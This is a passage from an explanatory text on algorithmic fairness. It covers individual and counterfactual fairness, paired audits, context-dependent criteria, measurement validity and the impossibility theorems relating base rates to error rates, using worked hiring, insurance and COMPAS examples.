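This approach takes the distances between people as given, but the whole moral judgement lies in choosing them. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same income and repayment record, but Ana has lived at one address for ten years and Ben has moved five times. The bank approves Ana with a probability of 0.9 and Ben with a probability of 0.4. If the distance measure counts only income and repayment, it might put them 0.05 apart, and the bank has wronged Ben. If it also counts changes of address, the distance might be 0.6, which would make the bank's decision fair. The inequality doesn't determine which measure is right.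 Perhaps Ben moved so often because landlords were quicker to evict members of his group. The employer and the critic in the hiring example could then disagree about whether d should count changes of address, much as they disagreed about base rates.

Dwork and colleagues consider the distance measure one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. They want it to be public, open to revision and preferably set by someone other than the bank, such as a regulator or a civil rights organisation. The choice of measure also affects what the condition guarantees for groups. They proved that it guarantees similar selection rates for two groups only if the groups as a whole are close together under that measure.

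### Learning the distance from people's judgements

Even if nobody can write down the right distance measure, we might be able to infer it from people's judgements. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, ask questions of the form "is person i more similar to j or to k?" Their algorithm adjusts the weight of each feature until the distances fit the answers. They prove that it quickly finds the true measure if the answers are all based on one true measure and people's inconsistencies follow a standard statistical pattern.

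Experiments with people give reason to doubt the first of these conditions. Nguyen and colleagues showed participants 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland. A similarity measure had rated the defendants in each pair as very alike, but a model had classified one as low risk and the other as high risk. When participants saw only criminal histories, they called the opposite predictions fair 54% of the time, even though the similarity measure implied that they were unfair.

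The figures were 56% for participants who also saw the defendants' race, 54% for those who saw sex and 58% for those who saw age, with no statistically significant differences. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a similarity measure should include age and sex but leave out race. The ratings do not support treating race differently from the other two, so that conclusion has to rest on other grounds, such as participants' written reasons and how US courts treat each attribute.

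In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) had ten annotators judge 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants from the COMPAS data. For each pair, they said whether a risk tool should treat the two people similarly. The profiles left out race, but each task's heading named the defendants' group. Agreement was about 0.55 for the Black pairs and 0.51 for the white pairs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shah fitted a distance measure to the majority's answers and then asked 60 other people how far apart the risk scores of two similar defendants could acceptably be. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical respondent had a 50% chance of accepting a gap of 0.039 in a panel of Black respondents and 0.063 in a panel of white respondents. The study could not establish that the panels differed from each other, but individuals within each panel certainly differed. Under a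 stricter criterion, the middle half of the white panel set limits ranging from 0.035 to 0.178.

Shah also found a simple way to satisfy such limits. One trained model exceeded them for 22% of the similar pairs. Shah then moved every score nine tenths of the way towards 0.5, so that a 0.70 became a 0.52 and a 0.40 became a 0.49. After that, none of the pairs tested exceeded the limits. But every score was still on the same side of 0.5, so a court with a threshold of 0.5 would have made the same decisions. A limit on scores is therefore much weaker than the limit that Dwork and colleagues placed on people's chances of each outcome.

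Asking more people to judge which applicants are similar still leaves some pairs unjudged, because 1,000 applicants form 499,500 pairs. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that no sample of judgements can guarantee that similar people are treated alike in every pair, and offers a weaker guarantee instead.

### Why distances fail with thousands of features

Shah's distance measure compares seven features. Software that processes text, images or browsing records may use thousands, and with that many features, distances become uninformative. The ordinary straight-line distance between two people is the square root of the sum of their squared differences on each feature. If the features are independent and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each squared difference averages 2, so with m features two random people are about √(2m) apart.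 That distance grows with m, but its standard deviation stays close to 1.

| Number of features | The closest 5% of pairs are nearer than | The farthest 5% of pairs are farther than | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 15.8 | 1.26 |
| 10,000 | 139.8 | 143.1 | 1.02 |

With 10,000 features, almost everyone is about equally far from everyone else, which is known as the *concentration of distances*. Differences that matter also have little effect on the total distance. If income is the only relevant feature, two people with the same income are typically 141.41 apart, and two people whose incomes differ by three standard deviations are typically 141.45 apart.

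Individual fairness then fails no matter how one scales the distances. If a typical pair of applicants is 0.05 apart, the bank has to treat all its applicants nearly alike, including those who will obviously never repay, while a typical distance of 1 puts almost no limit on how the bank treats anyone.

Real features are correlated, which reduces the effect, because a thousand features may vary in only a few dozen independent ways. A developer can also give most features little or no weight. But choosing the weights requires the same moral judgement, and there are far more weights to choose. The kind of measure that Shah and Olson and colleagues use has a weight for every feature and every pair of features, so seven features need 28 weights and 10,000 need about 50 million. A few hundred judgements cannot determine that many weights without strong assumptions about which features matter.

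### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, avoid comparing different people. They call a decision fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Let D(b) be the decision a person would have received as a member of group b, and let X be the person's other features. For every member of group a with features x, the criterion requires

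P(D(a) = 1 | X = x, G = a) = P(D(b) = 1 | X = x, G = a)

Both sides describe the same people. Blindness holds their other features fixed, but this criterion also changes whatever group membership affects. To work out what would change, an auditor needs a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The auditor usually also needs equations for the sizes of those effects.

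Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to like red cars. Members of one ethnic group also tend to like red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. To put numbers on it, suppose that a driver's taste for red equals the driver's aggression, plus 2 for members of the group. The calculation for a member with a taste of 5 has three steps:

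1. Infer the hidden quantity. The driver's aggression is 5 − 2 = 3.
2. Change the driver's group and leave the aggression as it is.
3. Recompute whatever depends on the group. The driver's taste for red is now 3.

An insurer that sets premiums by taste for red, without knowing drivers' ethnicity, charges this driver for a score of 5 but would have charged for a 3 if the driver had belonged to the other ethnic group. If the insurer first subtracts 2 from the scores of drivers in this driver's group, it charges for a 3 either way, so in this example it has to know a driver's ethnicity to be fair.

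A model is sure to meet the criterion if it uses only things that group membership does not affect, even indirectly, but few recorded features qualify. Kusner and colleagues tried to predict the first-year grades of 21,790 US law students on the assumption that race and sex affect both admission test scores and college grades. In one version, they used only the part of each that race and sex did not explain. In another, they inferred a hidden quantity, which they called knowledge, and used that instead. The typical error was 0.92 for the first version and 0.93 for the second, compared with 0.87 for a model with all the features. The increase is modest, but these models are fair only if the assumptions about causes are correct.

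Two people who look at the same records can easily assume different causes. Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least $45,000. On average, its applicants from group A earn $50,000 and those from group B earn $40,000. The lender refuses an applicant from group B who earns $40,000.

| | First causal graph | Second causal graph |
|---|---|---|
| Why B's applicants earn less | Employers pay each member of B $10,000 less | The lender advertised to B mainly in poor districts |
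| Arrow from group to income | Yes | No |
| This applicant's income as a member of A | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| The lender's decision in that case | Approve | Refuse |
| Verdict on the model | Unfair | Fair |

*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) explains the left-hand column in general terms. If group affects a feature, a model that uses that feature directly will usually fail. The lender's records fit both columns. A survey of people who never applied might settle this case, but more data will not always help. Kusner and colleagues concede that the equations behind a counterfactual are "in general unfalsifiable", because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations and even the same experiments.

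Hardt and colleagues constructed an example of this using two stories. In the first, a score combines an applicant's record with a stand-in for group membership, such as the languages spoken at home, which looks like profiling. In the second, the score is the applicant's wealth, which differs between the groups and determines who repays. They chose the numbers so that group, score and outcome are related in exactly the same way in both stories.

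The problem also affects COMPAS. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses a graph in which no chain of arrows leads from race to the score, so COMPAS counts as counterfactually fair by race. Someone who thinks that race affects where people live, and that police make more arrests in some neighbourhoods, would draw a chain of arrows from race to the criminal records that COMPAS uses. COMPAS would generally not count as counterfactually fair on that graph.

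Researchers have responded by reporting how much a fairness verdict depends on the causal graph. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) calculates how far an unrecorded common cause could distort a supposedly fair model. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) repeats the audit over many graphs and reports bounds on the result. These bounds show uncertainty that a single graph would hide, but they may be too wide to establish whether the model is fair.

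### Whether anyone can change only race or sex

Some critics reject the question of how a person would have been treated had their race been different. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, imagine an applicant called Nora and ask whether an admissions system would have rejected her had she not been Latina. Answering requires imagining a Nora who differs only in race. That might make sense if race were a biological trait like blood type, but Kasirzadeh and Smart consider this view scientifically outdated. If race consists largely of ancestry, social position and how others treat a person, then changing it also changes Nora's family, her schooling and much else. It is unclear whether the imagined Nora would still be similar enough to compare with the real one, and the verdict depends on which imagined world the auditor picks.

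Kusner and colleagues let the consequences of race change along with race, rather than holding everything else fixed. This does not fully answer the objection, because they still need a person to have some core traits, such as aggression or knowledge, that race has not affected. They reply that it would be counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes, and that talk of changing someone's race is shorthand for many narrower changes. For example, an experimenter can change the race that an employer perceives by putting different names on the same job application. Kasirzadeh and Smart find this reply inadequate because people disagree about what race is, and therefore about what it means to perceive it.

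Their point counts much more against broad claims about the effect of race than against the experiment, because an experimenter does not need a theory of race to swap two names and see whether the decision changes.

### What a paired test can show

A *paired test* submits two cases that are alike except for a sign of group membership, such as a name, and compares the decisions. The auditor needs no causal graph and no access to the model's inner workings. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Procaccia, 2026), a set of lecture notes, describes a version that Datta, Tschantz and Datta published in 2015. They created many Google accounts, set half to male and half to female, had all of them visit the same job-search sites, and recorded the advertisements each account then saw on a news page. An advertisement for executive jobs paying over $200,000 appeared 1,816 times for the male accounts and 311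 times for the female ones. Because the accounts otherwise behaved alike, the gender setting is the obvious explanation. The test could not show whether the cause was Google's system or the advertisers' instructions.

Researchers now run paired tests on language models too. If the model's decisions clearly differ when only a name or other sign of race changes, that sign affected the decision in the cases tested. But a name may also suggest class, age or religion, so a difference between two names may not be due to race.

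Finding no difference is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems, because a blind model will pass any test that changes only the protected attribute, however many proxies it uses. The bank that scored people only by neighbourhood, for example, would pass a test that swapped names, because both applications would give the same address.

A difference in treatment is not always unfair, either. Suppose an auditor sends the two car insurers a pair of drivers who both have a taste for red of 5 but differ in ethnicity. The blind insurer charges both for a 5 and passes the audit. The insurer that corrects for ethnicity charges one for a 5 and the other for a 3, and fails, even though it is the only one that charges each driver for aggression alone. An auditor who finds a difference must therefore determine whether the model penalises people for their group or uses the group to interpret another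 feature correctly.

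## The view that fairness depends on the setting

In the car insurance example, the insurer that considered drivers' ethnicity was the fairer one. A landlord who considered ethnicity when choosing tenants would be acting wrongly. Many researchers conclude from such contrasts that no criterion of fairness is right in every setting. The moderate version of this view is that the setting determines which criterion to use. The stronger version is that no measurement of a model can establish that it is fair, because fairness is a property of institutions, such as courts and employers, and of what they do to people.

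### How the setting affects the choice of measure

Sex is a good reason to treat people differently in some decisions and a bad one in others. Women's bodies clear the sleeping pill zolpidem more slowly than men's, and since 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration has recommended a lower dose for women. A dosing model that ignored sex could leave some women too drowsy to drive the next morning. An employer choosing electricians has no comparable reason to consider sex, and most people would object to a hiring model that gave women lower scores because of their sex, even if doing so made its predictions slightly more accurate. The traits an employer can reasonably consider also depend on the job, so a director casting the part of Martin Luther King can reasonably consider race.

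The harm from each kind of mistake also varies by setting. In *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, Deng and Varzi (2019) compare hiring with criminal justice. An employer can later dismiss an unsuitable hire, but a suitable applicant who is rejected gets no second chance. In criminal justice, a false positive can keep someone in jail who would not have committed another crime. An auditor might therefore look mainly at true positive rates for an employer and at false positive rates for a court.

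What counts as fair also depends on who gains from a positive decision. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) describes a model that decides who gets a preventive treatment with severe side effects. Two groups are born with the same risk of the disease, but one lives where nutritious food is hard to get, so more of its members will fall ill. Requiring equal selection rates to undo the effects of injustice, as someone might for job interviews, would force the clinic to withhold treatment from people in the deprived group who need it. Almost any applicant gains from an interview, but this treatment helps only people who would otherwise become ill.

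*A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) turns such reasoning into a flowchart with twelve criteria, including whether base rates are equal and which kind of mistake matters more. False positives matter more for a website that filters posts, because removing acceptable posts annoys its users, while false negatives matter more for a doctor looking for a fatal illness.

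A chart like this is useful, but developers cannot use it to decide whether to trust the data, which is the hardest question. Barr and colleagues recommend group measures to developers who suspect their data is biased, reasoning that these measures compare predictions with outcomes. Weerts and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that if the recorded outcomes are biased, comparing predictions with them cannot show whether a model is fair.

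### Two assumptions about the records

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) show how much fairness depends on trust in the data. They distinguish three "spaces" that a model connects.

- The *construct space* contains the true qualities on which a decision should depend, such as an applicant's knowledge of the job. A *construct* is a quality that nobody can observe directly.
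- The *observed space* contains the recorded features that stand in for those qualities, such as years of experience.
- The *decision space* contains the results, such as a prediction of how productive the applicant will be, or a yes or no.

Two people may be close together in one space and far apart in another. Suppose Carla and Dev know a job equally well, but Carla has done it for nine years and Dev, who learned faster, has done it for three. The distance between them is 0 in the construct space and perhaps 0.4 in the observed space. The *distortion* of the records is the largest difference between the two distances for any pair of people.

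Friedler and colleagues define fairness much as Dwork and colleagues do, but in terms of people's true qualities. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two people in the construct space, let e(x, y) be the distance between the decisions they receive, and choose two small limits, ε and ε′. A process is fair if, for every pair of people,

d(x, y) ≤ ε implies e(x, y) ≤ ε′

A model receives only the recorded features, so nobody can guarantee this without assuming something about how the records relate to the truth.

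One possible assumption is "what you see is what you get", meaning the distortion is tiny, say 0.01. People who are truly alike then have similar records, and a model that treats similar records similarly will be fair. Friedler and colleagues prove that without this assumption, nobody can guarantee fairness in their sense. If the distortion is large, Carla and Dev have different records, and nothing in those records shows that the difference is unimportant.

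The alternative is to assume that "we're all equal", meaning that the groups have similar abilities for the task overall, although individuals differ. If so, a large gap between groups in the records must come from how people made the records, and it is reasonable to demand equal selection rates.

These assumptions lead to opposite conclusions about the hiring example. The employer's records show 500 qualified applicants in group A and 200 in group B, out of 1,000 each. If the groups are equally qualified and the records for A are right, then B also has 500 qualified applicants, and the records undercount them by 300.

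| | If the records are faithful | If the groups are equally qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants in A | 500 | 500 |
| Qualified applicants in B | 200 | 500 |
| Share of A's qualified applicants selected | 60% | 60% |
| Share of B's qualified applicants selected | 60% | 24% to 32% |
| Verdict on the model | Fair | Unfair |
| Result of selecting 400 people from B, as from A | At least 200 of the 400 are unqualified | B gets the interviews it deserves |

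The fourth row gives a range because the model selected 40 people from B who are recorded as unqualified, but some or all of them may be qualified.

The employer cannot choose between the columns by studying its records, because the columns are based on different assumptions about whether those records are right. It could gather outside evidence by asking several supervisors to rate the same work without knowing who did it, and might find that B has 300 qualified applicants, a number between the two columns' figures. But such ratings could not refute people who treat the groups as equal for moral reasons. These people may accept that B's members are currently less qualified, blame this on bad schools, and refuse to hold it against the applicants.

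Even if the groups are equally qualified, equal selection rates help only when the employer can tell which people are qualified. Suppose supervisors mark every member of B ten points too low. An employer who requires 60 points from A and 50 from B then applies the same true standard to everyone. Weerts and colleagues contrast this kind of case with a disease that often causes no symptoms in one group, so doctors underestimate how common it is there. Raising that group's treatment rate would mean treating more people without knowing which are ill, and exposing the healthy ones to side effects with no benefit.

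### Fairness as a contested construct

Fairness is a construct, because nobody can observe it directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) recommends testing measures of fairness for reliability and validity, as social scientists do with measures of intelligence or social class.

A measure is *reliable* if it gives similar results each time it is repeated, as long as the thing it measures has not changed. A respected New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model of teacher effectiveness. Hardly anyone's teaching improves that much in a year, so the model was probably unreliable. An impact ratio calculated from ten applicants in each group would also be unreliable.

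A measure has *construct validity* if it captures what people want it to capture. A ruler that is an inch short gives the same answer every time, so it is reliable, but the answer is wrong. Validity is a matter of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of it. They mainly discuss content, convergent and consequential validity for fairness measures, but a fairness measure could fail on any of the seven.

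| Kind of validity | Question | How a fairness measure could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Equal selection rates condemn a perfect medical test if one group has more illness. |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Equal selection rates ignore how an employer chose people within each group. |
| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures of the same thing? | Error rates and calibration gave opposite verdicts on COMPAS. |
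| Discriminant | Does it avoid picking up other things? | False positive rates rise with the share of high-risk people, even under a single threshold. |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that are not part of it? | The measure shows no gap, but the people whom the employer rejected from one group do much better elsewhere than those it rejected from the other. |
| Hypothesis | Does it support plausible theories about the concept? | Employers with a proven record of discrimination score as well as others. |
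| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Police improve a court's figures by arresting more low-risk people. |

Content validity is especially hard to achieve because fairness is *essentially contested*, meaning that people understand it in several ways that vary with context and sometimes conflict. Jacobs and Wallach mention four philosophical accounts of equal opportunity and think that statistical comparisons between groups could capture at most two. An auditor should therefore say which understanding of fairness a measure is meant to represent, because otherwise no one can check how well it does so.

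Knowing this helps settle some disputes. Suppose two auditors agree that hiring is fair if equally qualified people have equal chances, but one judges qualification by supervisors' ratings and the other by sales figures. They disagree about measurement, so better evidence may resolve their dispute. But the employer and the critic in the hiring example disagree about what fairness is.

Jacobs and Wallach think the argument over COMPAS was also about values, and they worry that presenting the choice between calibration and equal error rates as a mathematical one hides it from the people it affects. They are right about the core of the argument, but part of it was about measurement. Evidence can help people who share ProPublica's concern work out whether the gap in false positive rates came from a double standard or from differences in how risk was distributed.

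### Unfairness in generated text

Deciding what a fairness measure should count is even harder for a language model, because the model writes text instead of answering yes or no. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) examines three widely used measures of stereotyping.

- *Marked Persons* counts the words that set one group apart from another, for example when a model describes a Black woman and a white woman.
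- *Counterfactual Sentiment Bias* has the model complete sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a friend is a baker or an accountant, and compares how positive the completions are.
- *Psycholinguistic Norms* uses a list of words that psychologists have scored for emotions such as joy and anger, and averages the scores of the words in the model's text.

A count of words, a distance between two sets of completions and an average emotion score have no common scale, and none comes with a level that counts as acceptable. They also detect different things. If a model keeps calling women of one race "exotic", the word count may register it, but the distance between completions may not, because the word sounds like praise.

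Truong and colleagues blame a missing step. They follow earlier researchers in dividing measurement into describing the setting, defining the concept precisely, turning the definition into a scoring procedure, and applying the procedure to data. Designers of fairness tests often skip the precise definition. To supply one, they have to decide which benefit or harm is at stake (b), which characteristics should make no difference to it (s), and which may justifiably make a difference (d). Fairness then requires that, for any two groups s and s′ and every level of d,

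F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

Here F is the distribution of the benefit, meaning what share of people get how much of it.

Some older criteria are special cases of this formula. Let b be an interview and s an applicant's sex. The formula requires equal selection rates if nothing can justify a difference between the sexes, and equal error rates if being qualified can justify one. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't specify what can justify a difference, but a developer who uses it has to write that choice down.

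All three stereotyping measures assume that nothing justifies a difference. This assumption is questionable when the test compares occupations, because a story about a hospice nurse's day may reasonably be sadder than one about a baker's. The acceptable rate of offensive replies also depends on the setting. Truong and colleagues suggest that people might tolerate a rate of 1% from a general assistant, but not from a chatbot that supports people with mental illness.

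### The case against judging a model by itself

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice, and that it makes no sense to attribute them to a tool separately from its social context. Computer scientists learn to treat a program as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore whatever surrounds it, a habit called *abstraction*. This makes code easy to reuse but leaves out the people who act on the outputs.

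Suppose a risk tool has equal false positive rates for Black and white defendants. Out of 100 defendants in each group who would not reoffend, it recommends detaining 20. If a judge follows all the recommendations for Black defendants but overrules half of those for white defendants, the court will needlessly detain 20 Black defendants and 10 white ones. The tool passes the fairness test even though the court's false positive rates are 20% and 10%. Ben Green and Yiling Chen found a similar disparity in an experiment where people judged defendants after seeing a risk score. On average, participants rated Black defendants as riskier than the algorithm did, and white defendants as less risky.

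Selbst and colleagues also object that formulas leave out how a decision came about. It is illegal to fire a worker because of race, but firing the same worker for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is identical. Similarly, a legal case that starts from the four-fifths rule can end with the question of whether the employer refused to use an equally effective but less discriminatory procedure. People change their standards of fairness through elections, court cases and campaigns, so a developer who writes one standard into software takes a side without public debate. Selbst and colleagues also doubt that a fairness method designed for one setting will suit another, which researchers can test by experiment.

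An audit of university admissions decisions can leave out other possible sources of unfairness. In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Individual departments did not show this pattern, and women had the higher admission rate in four of the six largest. The overall gap arose because women had more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants. An audit of each department's decisions would therefore find little wrong, but it would not cover how the university had divided its places among subjects, or whether schools had steered girls towards subjects with more applicants per place.

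Green argues for moving from "formal" to "substantive" fairness, which would account for the inequalities behind a decision and the harm that follows from it. Weerts and colleagues similarly argue that correcting for unequal schooling only when people apply for jobs does little to make up for that inequality, and that getting an interview does not guarantee applicants fair treatment in the rest of the hiring process.

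Tools also change how people behave. Jacobs and Wallach point out that school districts encouraged teaching to the test when they judged teachers by models based on pupils' test scores. Sometimes the best solution involves no technology, and UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* lists failure to recognise this among its warnings to developers. A court worried about missed hearings might prevent more of them by sending defendants reminders than by predicting who will not appear.

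Bias audits also have practical limits. To test for bias against gay applicants, an auditor has to know who is gay, and applicants may have good reasons to keep that private. Nor can auditors test for biases that nobody has thought of.

### When a fairness measure becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". Weerts and colleagues argue that fairness measures are particularly vulnerable to this because they are simple stand-ins for complicated moral ideas. Many developers turn these measures into targets by having a computer search for the most accurate decisions that keep the gap between groups below some limit. The computer may meet that limit in a way that nobody wanted.

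Suppose a disease has different symptoms in men and women, and the features in a model suit women better. The model finds 90% of the women who are ill and 70% of the men, with a false positive rate of 10% for both. Changing the thresholds cannot make the model better at telling ill men from healthy ones. But the method of Hardt and colleagues, which allows lotteries, can make it worse for women. For example, the clinic could ignore the model for a quarter of women and treat one in ten of them at random. The share of ill women who get treatment would then be

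0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%

The false positive rate for women would stay at 10%, so the error rates would be equal. Out of every 100 ill women, 20 more would go without treatment, and no man would be better off. Philosophers call this the *levelling-down objection* to equality. The objection is weaker when places are limited, as with interviews, because a mistaken rejection in one group frees a place for someone in the other.

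This example is a good argument against enforcing a fairness measure automatically, but not against using one to find problems. The original gap correctly showed that the model was worse for men, and the clinic could have responded by looking for better indicators of the disease in men. The lottery reduces the gap to zero, which hides the problem.

### What conflicting measures can show together

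People who favour formal measures can accept much of this criticism. If a judge overrules a tool selectively, an auditor can compare the judge's decisions instead of the tool's scores. Breaking down Berkeley's admissions figures by department explains what is puzzling about them. Institutions that use explicit measures also have to be open about choices they might prefer to leave vague, such as how many people a court is willing to detain to prevent one crime.

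An auditor also does not have to settle on one measure. Barr and colleagues report that, in 2018, Kleinberg and co-authors suggested examining each measure separately and judging the trade-offs in light of local law and culture. Barr and colleagues think this is too much work to do for every system and would rather establish which measures suit which fields.

In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) argue that conflicts between measures are useful. Each measure represents what some people mean by fairness, so dropping one leaves out their view. They compare fairness to intelligence, which psychologists study with several tests because no single test covers all of it. They also expect conflicting targets to offer some protection against Goodhart's law, since a model cannot exploit the quirks of one measure if it also has to do well on others. Part of their evidence for this comes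 from computer vision, where a method for handling conflicting goals made a model better at labelling the objects in a scene and judging their distance. Those tasks are very different from hiring or bail decisions, and two poorly chosen fairness targets could still do harm together.

The hiring example makes a better case for using several measures. In any group,

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate ÷ positive predictive value

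This gives selection rates of 0.50 × 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.40 for A and 0.20 × 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.16 for B. Only the base rates differ, so they account for the entire gap. An auditor with all the figures would know to check whether the supervisors' ratings are accurate and, if they are, to ask why a smaller share of B's applicants are qualified.

Somebody still has to decide what to do about the results, and a company with a dozen measures to choose from will be tempted to publish the one that makes it look best. A regulator could make selective reporting harder by naming the measures in advance and requiring the company to report them all.

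## Can the statistical definitions be satisfied together?

One model cannot always do well on every fairness measure. The model in the hiring example has equal true positive rates and equal positive predictive values, but its false positive rates are 20% and 5%. When base rates differ, equality on two of these measures rules out equality on the third, so even a more careful developer could not have closed this gap without making one of the other two measures unequal.

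### How base rates tie the error rates together

Take a group of N applicants with base rate p. Write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates and PPV for the positive predictive value. The employer selects TPR × p × N qualified people and FPR × (1 − p) × N unqualified people. PPV is the qualified share of everyone selected, so for each qualified person selected there are (1 − PPV) / PPV unqualified ones. Therefore

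FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

and, after rearranging,

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

This is the central formula of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017). The factor p / (1 − p) is the odds that a member of the group is qualified, and in the hiring example it is the only factor that differs between the groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
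| Odds of being qualified | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 |
| Unqualified people selected per qualified one | 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33 | 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33 |
| True positive rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate (the product) | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The odds differ by a factor of four, so the false positive rates do too. If the employer gave B the same error rates as A, it would select 120 qualified and 160 unqualified people from B, and the positive predictive value there would fall from 75% to 43%. It could not raise B's false positive rate to 20% and keep the predictive value at 75%, because even if it selected all 200 qualified people in B, it could add only 67 unqualified ones, a false positive rate of about 8%.

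The formula also helps estimate how much of an observed gap comes from base rates. In the COMPAS data, the odds of reoffending were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Even if the two groups had had equal predictive values and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, so base rates explain most, but not all, of the gap.

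A gap in false positive rates can cause harm even when it follows from arithmetic. Chouldechova considers a court that gives a longer sentence to everyone a tool labels high risk. If the label adds two years and the false positive rate is 20 percentage points higher in one group, people in that group who would not have reoffended serve an average of 0.4 years more than their counterparts in the other group.

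Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates for a similar reason. In any group,

selection rate = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

If both groups had a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 20%, the employer would select 40% of A and 28% of B. Selection rates could also be equal only if the true positive rate equalled the false positive rate, in which case qualified applicants would be no more likely to be selected than unqualified ones. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also attributes this conflict to the difference in base rates.

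### The theorem about risk scores

One might hope that the conflict arises only because a threshold turns a detailed score into a crude yes or no. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it does not. They combine calibration within groups with two other conditions on a score:

- *Balance for the positive class*: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
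- *Balance for the negative class*: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions are the equivalents of equal true and false positive rates for scores. By the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

The proof needs only two equations, one for each group. In the hiring example, let x be the average score of unqualified applicants and y that of qualified applicants. Balance makes x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of qualified people in it. With 1,000 applicants in each group,

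Group A: 500x + 500y = 500

Group B: 800x + 200y = 200

From the first equation, y = 1 − x. Substituting this into the second gives 600x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1. Every unqualified applicant has a score of 0 and every qualified applicant a score of 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and many values of x and y would satisfy them.

An imperfect score gives some points to unqualified people and withholds some from qualified people, and calibration requires these two totals to match within each group. Group A has one unqualified person for each qualified one, so the average gain per unqualified person equals the average loss per qualified person. Group B has four unqualified people for each qualified one, so the average gain is only a quarter of the average loss. The groups cannot have both the same average gain and the same average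 loss unless both averages are zero.

The theorem covers almost any way of producing scores, so a human judge who estimates risks faces the same limits as a formula. Kleinberg and colleagues allow the score to depend on group membership and on chance. They also assume it draws on the exact probability of the outcome for every combination of features, so more records of the same kind would not help. New features might help, because they could improve the predictions.

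When groups have equal base rates, a score can satisfy all three conditions, but it won't necessarily do so. In Hedden's coin example, the two rooms had equal base rates but unequal error rates. Giving everyone the common base rate as their score always satisfies the conditions, but that score is useless for deciding whom to select.

A developer might try to create this exception by adding or removing training records until the groups' base rates match, but this doesn't change the applicants. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites an experiment in which Sariola and co-authors resampled hiring data this way. The result appeared fair on the usual measures, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10 percentage points.

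### How the conflict shrinks as predictions improve

The theorem rules out perfect agreement, but people who choose a model also need to know how large the disagreement will be. Elzayn and Goldin derived an exact answer for scores that are *globally calibrated*, meaning calibrated for everyone taken together but not necessarily within each group. For such a score and a yes-or-no outcome,

weighted miscalibration + weighted error imbalance = mean squared error × gap in group share

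On the right side, the *mean squared error* is the average squared difference between a person's score and their outcome, coded as 1 or 0. The gap in group share is A's share of the people who have the outcome minus A's share of the people who don't.

On the left, miscalibration compares how often members of A and B with the same score have the outcome. Error imbalance compares the average scores of members of A and B who have the same outcome. The weights are larger where there are many people and both groups are well represented.

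The identity also applies to yes-or-no decisions. Of the 560 applicants the employer selects, 420 are qualified, so selection is equivalent to a score of 0.75. Of the 1,440 it rejects, 280 are qualified, so rejection is equivalent to a score of 0.19. The mean squared error of these scores is 0.165. Group A makes up 71% of the qualified applicants and 38% of the unqualified ones, a gap of 0.33. The product of the error and the gap is 0.0545, and this amount must appear somewhere among four comparisons.

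| Comparison | Group A | Group B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, among people selected | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Qualified, among people rejected | 33% | 10% | 0.0417 |
| Selected, among qualified people | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Selected, among unqualified people | 20% | 5% | 0.0128 |

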